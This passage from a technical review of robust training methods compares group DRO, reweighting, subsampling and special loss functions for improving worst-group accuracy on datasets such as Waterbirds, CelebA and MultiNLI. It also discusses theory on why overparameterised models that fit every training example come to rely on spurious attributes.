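| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
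| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, all six networks fitted almost every training example, even in the worst group. Average test accuracy was high, at about 97% on Waterbirds, 95% on CelebA and 82% on MultiNLI, but worst-group test accuracy was far lower.

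Under these settings, group DRO raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points, from 60.0% to 76.9%, although Sagawa and colleagues write that it brought no improvement. Their statement is right for CelebA, and the 0.7-point difference on MultiNLI is small enough to be chance. Shen, He and colleagues (2026) closely reproduced the Waterbirds figure in *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization*. They ran group DRO with the same default penalty and got 76.5% on Waterbirds and 42.0% on CelebA.

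The argument about zero training loss applies only to the end of training, so it may explain less than it seems to. Before then, the losses are above zero, so the group weights can influence which of the many perfect fits the network reaches. This may have happened on Waterbirds, but it would not explain why CelebA showed no such effect.

### Stronger penalties and early stopping

For the strong penalty, the researchers raised $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. For early stopping, they trained for one pass through the images and three through the sentences. In both cases the networks no longer fitted all the training data.

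With average-loss training, these changes reduced accuracy on the rare groups in the image datasets. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with the strong penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping. When a network cannot fit every example, it can most easily keep the average loss low by fitting the large groups rather than the 56 exceptions.

Under group DRO, the same changes raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 41.1% to 86.7% with the strong penalty and to 88.3% with early stopping. The network could not fit every training photograph, and the group weights kept it from losing accuracy on blond men. Because a less flexible network also memorises less, most of its training accuracy carried over to new photographs.

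The effect of flexibility therefore depended on the training objective. On both image datasets, the most flexible of the three versions had the best worst-group performance under average-loss training and the poorest under group DRO. This fits both general arguments about flexibility, that a flexible model does not need to sacrifice one group for another and that it can deal with a rare group by memorising it.

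On MultiNLI, unlike on the bird and face datasets, none of the seven penalty strengths the researchers tried on BERT improved worst-group accuracy. Early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7% but hardly changed the result of average-loss training.

The stronger penalty may not be the only cause of these differences. The runs with a strong penalty also used a lower learning rate, by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA, because training was unstable otherwise. But the results are repeatable. Shen, He and colleagues got 84.2% on Waterbirds and 85.4% on CelebA with group DRO and the same strong penalties.

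Comparing the two methods under identical settings also exaggerates the benefit of group DRO. With early stopping, group DRO leads by 79 points on Waterbirds, but anyone concerned about the worst group would run average-loss training for more than a single pass. When the researchers chose the best settings for each method separately, group DRO led by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI.

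Group DRO can also work with imperfect group labels. In another CelebA experiment, the researchers withheld the label for sex and instead supplied five related or irrelevant attributes, such as wearing lipstick, smiling and having an oval face, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it had the right labels and 37.8% for average-loss training.

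### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, models generalise worse on small groups than on large ones. The Waterbirds model's accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test data on the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point on the largest. Equal training losses would therefore still leave the model performing worse on the smallest group in use.

Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding an estimate of the generalisation gap to each group's training loss:

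$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \left\{\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

The developer chooses the constant $C$ using validation data. The square root comes from statistical theory, where bounds on the generalisation gap often shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the adjustment is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only about 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. If the waterbirds had a training loss of 0.3 and the landbirds 0.4, the adjusted losses would be 0.57 and 0.43, so training would concentrate on the waterbirds instead of the landbirds. In average-loss training, the adjustments would add up to a constant and have no effect.

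The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the groups' generalisation gaps were more similar, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Setting $C$ too high overcompensates. With $C = 4$ on Waterbirds, the small groups did better but the large groups did worse.

### Comparison with reweighting

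A simpler way to help rare groups is to give them a fixed extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues did this by drawing training examples from every group equally often. They trained all three methods with several penalty strengths, and kept the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation data. These were the test results, in per cent, with standard errors for the worst group:

| Dataset | Worst group, average loss | Worst group, reweighting | Worst group, group DRO | Average, average loss | Average, reweighting | Average, group DRO |
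|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 91.4 ± 1.1 | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 ± 3.7 | 83.3 ± 2.8 | 88.9 ± 2.3 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 ± 1.6 | 64.8 ± 1.6 | 77.7 ± 1.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |

On the two image datasets, reweighting achieved most of what group DRO did. The remaining differences were 3.4 points on Waterbirds, only about two standard errors, and 5.6 points on CelebA, only about one and a half. The CelebA figures are especially uncertain because, judging from the standard errors, the test set has only about 180 blond men. The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs.

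Group DRO also had the advantage of an extra constant, $C$, that the researchers could tune. Without the adjustment that $C$ controls, group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds with a strong penalty and 86.0% with early stopping. Both figures are below the 88.0% for reweighting, although these group DRO runs involved less tuning.

The result is much clearer on MultiNLI. Reweighting made the rarest group about 23 times as common as in the data, and worst-group accuracy was slightly lower than with average-loss training. The researchers think that training overemphasised the rare group, which hurt performance on the others. Group DRO avoids this because a group's weight depends on its current loss, not its size. Once the model does well on a rare group, weight can shift to other groups.

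The three datasets became standard tests for later methods, including cheaper ones such as last-layer retraining.

### When a fixed reweighting is enough

Group DRO changes its weights during training, but fixed weights may produce the same final model. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist if the loss is convex and some technical conditions hold. The proof treats DRO as a game in which one player chooses the model and the other chooses the mix of groups. In the convex case, this game has an equilibrium, so the DRO model minimises the average loss on one fixed mix.

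For example, suppose a model is a single number $\theta$, with a loss of $(\theta+1)^2$ for group A and $4(\theta-1)^2$ for group B. DRO minimizes the higher of the two losses, which gives $\theta = 1/3$, where both groups have a loss of 1.78. Weighting the groups equally gives $\theta = 0.6$, with losses of 2.56 for A and 0.64 for B. Weights of two-thirds for A and one-third for B give the DRO answer, but these weights don't depend on the groups' sizes, and finding them requires solving the DRO problem or something equally hard.

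Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, use uncertainty sets to distinguish reweighting, which trains a model for one chosen mix of groups, from group DRO, which trains it for the worst of many mixes. In their experiments on images and on models of human preferences, the best robust method depended on the task, the measure of success and the validation data.

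If the loss is not convex, there may be no suitable weights. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points. A compromise setting of the model has a loss of 0.6 on both points, while each of two extreme settings has a low loss on one point and a loss of 1.0 on the other. If the low loss is 0.1, equal weights give each extreme an average loss of 0.55, which is lower than the compromise's 0.6. Unequal weights lower the average for one of the extremes further. Every fixed weighting therefore leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0, although the compromise achieves 0.6.

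Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, analyse how close DRO and rebalancing are when the loss is not convex. They prove that at any solution of a DRO problem with finitely many groups and differentiable losses, the average loss over some mix of the groups has zero gradient. Otherwise, a small change to the parameters could lower every group's loss at once, and the solution would not be optimal.

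However, a flat point need not be a minimum. In Słowik and Bottou's example, the two groups' losses are $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, plus a tiny term that keeps $w$ from growing without limit. The DRO solution is $w = 0$, where both losses are 0.76. The equally weighted average is also flat there, but at a peak. At $w = 3$ the average is close to zero, while the first group's loss has risen to almost 1. Gradient descent on the average would therefore move away from the DRO solution. Słowik and Bottou suspect that this rarely happens in very flexible networks, but say more evidence is needed.

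They also prove a result in the other direction. Suppose the developer subtracts a constant $r_g$ from each group's expected loss $R_g(\theta)$ and then minimises the highest difference:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \big\{R_g(\theta) - r_g\big\}$$

Any model that is a local minimum for some fixed weighting is also a local minimum of this problem for some choice of the constants. Choosing weights and choosing constants are therefore largely two ways of deciding how much loss to accept for each group. Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for group size is one way to set the constants.

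The choice matters because some groups may be harder to serve for reasons that training cannot fix, such as poor cameras. Suppose a model trained only on group A could reach a loss of 0.1, and one trained only on group B could reach 0.5. Ordinary group DRO would let A's loss rise as high as 0.5 in return for any improvement for B, however small, which is a form of levelling down. With constants of 0.1 and 0.5, training instead favours a model whose loss on each group is close to that of the group's own best model.

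In a linear-classifier example from Słowik and Bottou, switching from average-loss training to DRO raised accuracy on the minority from 58% to 82% but lowered it on the majority from 97% to 83%. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the sizes of the groups and what the classifier is for.

They advise finding the best achievable result for each group separately before using DRO. If a model does badly on a group even when the developer trains it for that group alone, DRO cannot help, and the developer should look for better data or a better model. They also recommend a trial deployment, followed by a search through the worst errors for groups nobody had thought of.

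Słowik and Bottou agree with Sagawa and colleagues that, for networks that fit every training example, regularisation matters more than the choice between DRO and reweighting. They cite unpublished experiments by David Lopez-Paz in which simple rebalancing improved performance on the worst group as much as regularised group DRO.

### Changes inside a minority group

Group DRO protects against changes in group sizes, but it relies on the training examples representing each group well, which is doubtful with only 56 photographs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) therefore uses an uncertainty set with two levels. The groups' shares can vary freely, as in group DRO, and the distribution within each group can also shift by up to a distance $\epsilon_g$.

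For the second level, Jo and colleagues use a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples would have to move and so allows for examples that nobody has collected, such as a kind of waterbird missing from the training set. A chi-square ball would not be enough, because it only reweights existing examples. They measure the movement in the network's representation of an image just before the final layer. During training, the algorithm shifts each representation by up to $\epsilon_g$ in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the group weights and the model as usual.

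The permitted distance is $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so smaller groups get more protection. On Waterbirds, the distance for the smallest group is about eight times that for the largest.

The researchers tested the method by changing what the rarest group contained between training and test. In CelebA, the blond men in the training set had no glasses, while all those in the test set wore them. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. In a third dataset, of coloured handwritten digits, the researchers rotated one group of test digits by 90 degrees.

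| Dataset | Group DRO, original test | Two-level method, original test | Group DRO, changed minority | Two-level method, changed minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 73.6% | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | 90.6% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 90.4% | 59.8% | 72.1% |

On CelebA, adding glasses lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy by almost 30 points, and the two-level method recovered 12 of those points. On the original datasets, the two methods had nearly equal worst-group accuracy.

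Oddly, both methods did better on the changed version of Waterbirds than on the original. Jo and colleagues traced this to three landbird species that the dataset mislabels as waterbirds. With the labels corrected, worst-group accuracy on the original task was 94.1% for group DRO and 95.1% for the two-level method. The wrong labels had lowered group DRO's score by 3.5 points, about as much as its advantage over reweighting in the 2019 experiment, so small differences between methods on Waterbirds are weak evidence that one is better.

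### Learning the group weighting

Robust training leaves the developer with several settings to choose, and the results can depend heavily on them. Shen, He and colleagues proposed learning some of them from validation data. Their version of group DRO subtracts a penalty when the group weights move away from equality:

$$\max_q\ \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta) - \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_g\left(q_g - \frac{1}{m}\right)^2$$

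Setting $\eta = 0$ puts all the weight on the worst group, while a very large $\eta$ keeps the weights equal. For two groups with losses of 0.2 and 1.5, $\eta = 5$ gives weights of 0.37 and 0.63. The method trains the network's final layer on the training data with this objective, while adjusting $\eta$ and the rest of the network to lower the worst-group loss on the validation data.

With the default penalty on large parameters, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 42.0% for group DRO. On Waterbirds the figures were 83.6% and 76.5%. Learning the weighting thus removed much of the need for strong regularisation. But average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.3% to 90.1%. The comparison is also not quite fair, because the method uses validation images to train most of the network, while group DRO uses them only to choose settings. By the proportions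 that Sagawa and colleagues give, the Waterbirds validation set has about 140 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set.

Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, extended the method in September 2026 so that it also learns the distances $\epsilon_g$ in the two-level uncertainty set. They used changed minority groups like those of Jo and colleagues, and added CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments. There, the toxic comments that mentioned Black people never mentioned white people in the training set, but always did in the test set. Worst-group accuracies were as follows:

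| Method | Coloured digits | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 59.2% | 34.8% |
| Two-level method | 72.7% | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| Learned weighting only | 73.9% | 77.0% | 57.9% |
| Learned weighting and distances | 74.2% | 82.8% | 57.4% |

Most of the improvement on CivilComments came from learning the weighting, though average accuracy fell from 87.8% with group DRO to 78.5% with the full method. On CelebA, protection against changes within groups added almost six points. Trying a few distances and keeping the best gave 82.5%, and learning the distances was hardly better, so its main benefit is convenience.

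The same researchers also tested a version for training data without group labels. It needs group labels for a small part of the validation data (15% on CelebA) and trains a second model to estimate the groups of the other examples. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 76.7%, compared with 66.7% for the best of six alternatives. On CivilComments it was 68.2%, higher than any of the methods with full group labels.

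## Widening a network until it fits every training example

The 2019 study of group DRO varied how strongly its networks were regularised, but not how large they were. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) varied size directly, comparing larger and smaller models trained on the same data. The larger models did worse on small groups even as their average accuracy rose, which is the main evidence that flexibility can hurt. The study tests whether size amplifies the gap between groups, but it doesn't test retraining on a changing user base or using separate models for separate groups.

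### Larger models on CelebA and Waterbirds

The researchers reused CelebA, where the rarest group is blond men, and Waterbirds, where the rarest group is waterbirds on land. For CelebA, they trained a small image network, ResNet10, at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they took fixed features from a pretrained network, multiplied them by a random matrix, set negative results to zero and trained only a linear classifier on top. They varied the size of this second model by changing the number of random features from 1 to 10,000.

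They trained these models with reweighting, this time dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the data, and then again with average-loss training. The table shows worst-group error on test data.

| Training | Model size | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted | Best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Reweighted | Large enough to fit every example | over 60% | 42.4% at best |
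| Average loss | Any size | over 50% | about 44% |

With reweighting, the best small models had a worst-group training error of 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds. The large models made no training mistakes, yet they misclassified most new photographs of blond men. The CelebA test set contains few blond men, but the rise in error on this group is far too large to be due to chance. Average test error fell with model size on both datasets.

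The last row of the table shows that under average-loss training the worst group did badly at every size. Increasing the size therefore removed the benefit of reweighting but did not create the failure. On this evidence, a developer who never reweights has no reason to prefer a small model, and would give up average accuracy by choosing one. The lowest average errors under average-loss training, 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds, both came from very large models.

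Much stronger regularisation, which penalises large parameters, stopped large reweighted models from fitting every training example and greatly reduced their worst-group error. On CelebA a small network was still best for the worst group, but on Waterbirds larger models now did better. The harm therefore seems to come more from fitting every example, which size makes possible, than from size itself.

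### A simulation with two conditions

Real photographs differ in too many ways to show why this happens, so the researchers built an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples. The label and the spurious attribute are each either 1 or −1, and they match in 90% of the examples. Each input contains 100 core numbers centred on the label, with a noise variance of 100, and 100 spurious numbers centred on the attribute, with a noise variance of 1.

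Averaging the 100 core numbers reduces the variance from 100 to 1, and the average has the wrong sign for 15.9% of examples in every group. The average of the spurious numbers identifies the attribute almost perfectly. A classifier that relies on it is right about nearly all of the majority and wrong about nearly all of the minority, for an overall error rate of 10%. Because this is lower than 15.9%, average-loss training does badly at every model size. Under reweighting, the spurious attribute predicts the label no better than chance, so a small model has to use the core feature.

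The simulation showed the same pattern as the photographs. With reweighting, a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while large models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious numbers with noise centred on zero, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

Size did harm only under two conditions: the majority had to be large, and the spurious attribute had to be less noisy than the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples that a model has to memorise to reach zero training error. A model that relies on the spurious attribute must memorise the examples that contradict it, and a model that relies on the core feature must memorise those where noise has flipped the sign. A rough count for their simulation gives these figures:

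| Simulated data | To memorise, using the spurious attribute | To memorise, using the core feature | Effect of size on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% majority, spurious attribute much less noisy | 300 | about 480 | Harmful |
| 50% majority, spurious attribute much less noisy | 1,500 | about 480 | Helpful |
| 90% majority, equal noise | about 680 | about 480 | Near the point where harm begins |

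### Why a perfect fit can favour the spurious attribute

The researchers proved a version of this for a simpler, linear model. Each input has one core number, one spurious number and $N$ numbers that are pure noise. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the sum is its prediction. The model becomes more flexible as $N$ grows, because it can use the noise to tell individual examples apart.

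The proof starts with a model that can classify every training example correctly. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-z})$ for a score of $z$ in the right direction, never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by making all the scores larger. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that a linear model's parameters then grow without limit, but their direction settles on the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary.

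Reweighting does not change this classifier. Giving an example a weight of 100 has the same effect as including 100 copies of it, and adding copies does not move the closest example. The loss formula also shows this. For large scores the logistic loss is close to $e^{-z}$, and $100e^{-z}$ is about $e^{-(z-4.6)}$, so the weight acts like subtracting 4.6 from the score. The effect of that subtraction shrinks as the score grows, from substantial at 5 to negligible at 500.

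The maximum-margin classifier is also the smallest one that fits the data. If a classifier of length 1 has a smallest margin of 0.2, multiplying it by 5 gives every example a margin of at least 1. A larger margin requires less stretching, so finding the maximum margin amounts to solving

$$\min_w\ \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ \ge\ 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Memorising an example adds to this norm. When $N$ is very large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles, and each has a squared length of about $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of one example's noise vector to the parameters changes that example's score by $\alpha\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ and leaves the other scores almost unchanged. It also adds $\alpha^2\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared norm. Raising one score by $b$ therefore adds $b^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$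 to the squared norm, and memorising twice as many examples adds about twice as much.

For $n$ training examples, of which $n_{\min}$ are in the minority, the researchers prove two bounds. One applies to a particular classifier that ignores the core feature, and the other to every classifier that ignores the spurious attribute:

$$\lVert w_{\text{spurious}}\rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}}\rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

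The $\gamma$ terms are constants. The penalty for relying on the spurious attribute grows with the size of the minority, while the penalty for relying on the core feature grows with the size of the whole dataset.

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, 100 of them in the minority, and the spurious attribute has almost no noise. A model that relies on the spurious attribute has to memorise about 100 examples. If the core feature has a noise variance of 1, it has the wrong sign for 15.9% of examples, so a model that relies on the core feature has to memorise roughly 1,600. The minimum-norm solution will therefore rely on the spurious attribute and memorise the minority, and it will fail on new minority examples because their noise is different.

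This count is a simplification, because fitting an example far on the wrong side of the boundary adds more to the norm than fitting one that falls just short of the margin, and a model can use both features at once. If the noise vectors are exactly at right angles, fitting every example takes a squared norm of about $400/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ with the spurious attribute and $4{,}600/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ with the core feature, which is still more than ten times as much.

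The theorem itself covers classifiers that mix the two features. The minimum-norm classifier can memorise at most one in 200 majority examples. Because the core feature is noisy, a classifier that memorises so few must rely heavily on the spurious attribute. The minimum-norm classifier's worst-group error is therefore at least two-thirds, with high probability, once $N$ is large enough. In a comparable setting with unlimited data and no noise features, the reweighted model's worst-group error is below one quarter.

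The proof's conditions are extreme. The minority can make up at most one in 2,001 examples and must contain at least 100, so the training set needs more than 200,000 examples. The minority is far too large to meet the first condition in both the 10,000-example illustration and Waterbirds, where it makes up about 5% of the images. Harm can evidently occur without that condition, since the simulation showed it with a minority of 10%.

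Some evidence suggests that the same mechanism operates in deep networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the high training accuracy on minority examples to a small portion of a network's neurons. In tests, altering these neurons greatly reduced accuracy on minority groups but changed it very little on majority groups.

### Discarding examples instead of reweighting them

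If the core feature is hard to use on a large majority, a developer can make the majority smaller by subsampling, which means randomly discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest. The developer then trains on the rest with the ordinary average loss.

In the example with 10,000 points, suppose the minority consists of two groups of 50. Subsampling leaves 50 examples in each of four groups, or 200 in total. A model that relies on the spurious attribute must still memorise 100 examples, but one that relies on the core feature now has to memorise only about 32. Reweighting the full dataset balances the groups' total weights but doesn't change how many examples either model must memorise. It acts like adding copies of minority examples, and a model that has memorised an example already fits its copies.

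On CelebA, subsampling kept 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best small network trained with reweighting on all the data. With subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group error on both image datasets and in the simulation.

Subsampling has substantial drawbacks. It requires a group label for every training example, and on Waterbirds it would leave only 224 photographs. It also loses much of the average accuracy of large models. The large CelebA network trained with average loss had an average error of 4.6%, so subsampling more than doubled the overall number of mistakes while making far fewer on blond men. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that new methods might remove the need to choose between a large model and the full dataset.

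### Weights that lose their effect during training

Byrd and Lipton had already found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) that importance weights can stop mattering in real networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to that number.

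The differently weighted networks also made similar predictions for individual images. After a majority vote over nine runs of each version, 82% of the 17 versions agreed on the label for a typical test image. Among runs with the same weighting but different random starting points, 78% agreed.

The weights' effect took a long time to disappear. A BERT language model trained to recognise paraphrases needed more than 100 passes through the training data to settle under the more extreme weights, although developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Penalising large parameters preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not. This fits the theory, because dropout does not stop the parameters from growing. By contrast, subsampling one of the animals clearly changed the predictions.

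Byrd and Lipton noted that if the influence of the weights depends on the penalty or on when training stops, a developer has to tune an apparently unrelated setting to get the intended effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the findings in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to weights that change during training, which covers group DRO and most other kinds of DRO. Its simplest result concerns linear models with more parameters than examples, trained with the squared loss. Every training step adds a multiple of each example's input to the parameters. The weights affect the size of each multiple, but only one combination of the inputs fits all the labels.

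For instance, suppose two training examples have inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and labels 1 and −1. Starting from zero, training can only reach parameters of the form $a(1,0,0)+b(0,1,1)$. Fitting both labels requires $a=1$ and $b=-0.5$, however the examples are weighted. The result was confirmed in an experiment on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, in which average-loss training, reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

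They also prove that the result holds approximately for very wide neural networks, and that a weak penalty does not change it much. If the training loss of a penalised network falls below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of average-loss training by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Reweighting can therefore help only if the penalty makes the network fit its training data noticeably worse.

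These theorems assume that training continues for a very long time and that the network behaves almost like a linear model. The group DRO study's results match the theorems on CelebA but not on Waterbirds, where group DRO helped even with a weak penalty.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why the early phase is different. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With the standard loss, the network learned to separate the two common digits by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With reweighting, it made balanced progress on all of them by step 70.

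In one mathematical model of training, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. Distinctions among common classes are stronger by a factor equal to the square root of the imbalance, so with ten times as many examples, the common classes are separated about 3.2 times as fast. Weights proportional to the inverse square root of class size make all the speeds equal. Training with or without these weights still ends at the same solution, so the benefit depends on stopping before training reaches it.

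The usual weights can also be wrong for models that have not reached this final phase. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses last-layer retraining, which keeps a network's features and refits only its final classifier. In its theory, the best weight for a rare class is the usual ratio of class sizes plus a correction that depends on how overparameterised the model is and on the size of the minority. In a simulation where the rare class made up 20% of the data, the corrected weight did far better on the worst class than the standard one.

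### A loss function that preserves the weights

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, dispute that overparameterisation is to blame. Weights fade, they argue, because standard classification losses shrink exponentially as scores grow. They propose a loss that shrinks more slowly:

$$\ell_{\alpha,\beta}(z)=\begin{cases}\ell_{\text{left}}(z) & \text{if } z<\beta\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{[z-(\beta-1)]^{\alpha}} & \text{if } z\ge\beta\end{cases}$$

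The loss $\ell_{\text{left}}$, which applies to examples that the model gets wrong or only just gets right, can be an ordinary loss such as a rescaled logistic loss. When $\alpha=1$, the loss for a large score $z$ is close to $1/z$. Doubling every score then roughly halves every loss and leaves their ratios nearly unchanged, so an example with a weight of 100 keeps its extra influence however large the scores become.

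For linear models that can fit all the data, training with this loss converges to the direction $\theta$ of length 1 that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{\big(y_i\, x_i\cdot\theta\big)^{\alpha}}$$

The weights $w_i$ remain in the formula, and examples with larger weights get larger margins. With $\alpha=1$ and two examples of equal length at right angles to each other, the ratio of the margins is the cube root of the ratio of the weights. One example therefore needs eight times the weight of the other to get twice the margin.

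The cube also appears in the researchers' main theorem, which concerns a common and a rare class. If the common class is $\tau$ times as large as the rare one, the weight on the rare class should be about $\tau^3$. For a tenfold imbalance, that is 1,000 instead of the usual 10. With this weight, the test error can fall to zero as the amount of data and the number of dimensions grow, provided the classes are far enough apart. The maximum-margin classifier, by contrast, has an error of at least one-eighth when the imbalance is severe.

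The researchers then trained deep networks without regularisation until they fitted every example. One task used 5,000 images of cats and 500 of dogs, including those set aside for validation, and the other used 2% of CelebA, with 33 photographs in the smallest group. Reweighting had little effect with the standard loss but improved accuracy with the new one. When both losses were reweighted, the new one was more accurate by up to 9%. Raising the usual weights to the power of 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA improved accuracy further. Training was unstable at higher powers, so the researchers could not test the cube that the theory recommends.

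These experiments show that weighting the training examples can still affect a network that fits all of them, but they do not show that the new loss is the best option. Subsampling with the standard loss was a strong competitor, and early stopping improved both losses. The theorem covers rare classes and includes no spurious attribute, so only the CelebA experiment is directly relevant to the problem that Sagawa and colleagues studied.

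Zhai and colleagues accept that their result for linear classifiers does not apply to the new loss. Their result for the squared loss still holds, because it does not depend on how a loss behaves at very large scores. They list the new loss as one of three promising directions. Another is to require larger margins for smaller groups, which works only if the adjustment multiplies the scores, because training eventually cancels out a fixed amount added to them. The third is to use more data or a better starting point, such as a pretrained network.

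### Other reasons for relying on a spurious attribute

The theory so far assumes that the spurious attribute is less noisy than the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledged that this is not always true, and that a core feature might instead be accurate but complicated. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies such a case. The label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither is informative by itself. A third input matches the label in most examples. If it matches in 90%, a model that copies it is 90% accurate on average but wrong on every example in the minority.

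A feature's scale can also matter. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) analyse data much like those in the 2020 theorem, except that the core and spurious features are equally noisy and the spurious one has a larger scale. The maximum-margin classifier favours the spurious feature because a feature with larger values needs a smaller parameter to produce the same score, and so adds less to the norm.

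Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. It requires no group labels and no knowledge of which attribute is spurious. Their simulation had a 10% minority and a spurious feature on five times the scale of the core feature. Whitening gave almost perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples, and it still did far better than ordinary training when there were more.

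They also derive the final parameters for very large datasets with more noise features than examples. At the simulation's noise levels, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to a typical score and the spurious feature about 0.02. The method is less reliable when the number of noise features is close to the number of examples, because whitening can then greatly magnify directions that contain no useful information.

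A preference for large margins can lead a model to rely on a spurious attribute even without overparameterisation. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows this for a linear task in which the core feature determines the label perfectly and the spurious attribute adds no information. The paper proposes losses that encourage equal margins on all examples, which removes the incentive to use the spurious attribute to increase some margins.

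In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study average-loss training with the squared loss. To measure how much a model relies on the background, they imagine replacing the boat in a photograph with an unrelated object while keeping the blue water, then calculate how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label. Linear regression without a penalty, given more examples than inputs, doesn't rely on the background on average. Adding a penalty creates this reliance, which is still increasing with the penalty at the value that gives the lowest test loss. This may help explain why a strong penalty reduced worst-group accuracy so much under average-loss training in the group DRO study.

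They then show that a very large random-feature model makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty of

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda$$

There are $2d$ inputs, $n$ examples and $p$ parameters. The penalty the developer chose is $\lambda$, and $\tilde\mu^2/\mu_1^2$ measures how far the model's activation function is from a straight line. The first term remains even if $\lambda$ is zero, so the large model can pick up the spurious feature without any explicit penalty. But this term does not depend on $p$, so once a model is very large, making it larger should not increase its reliance on the background.

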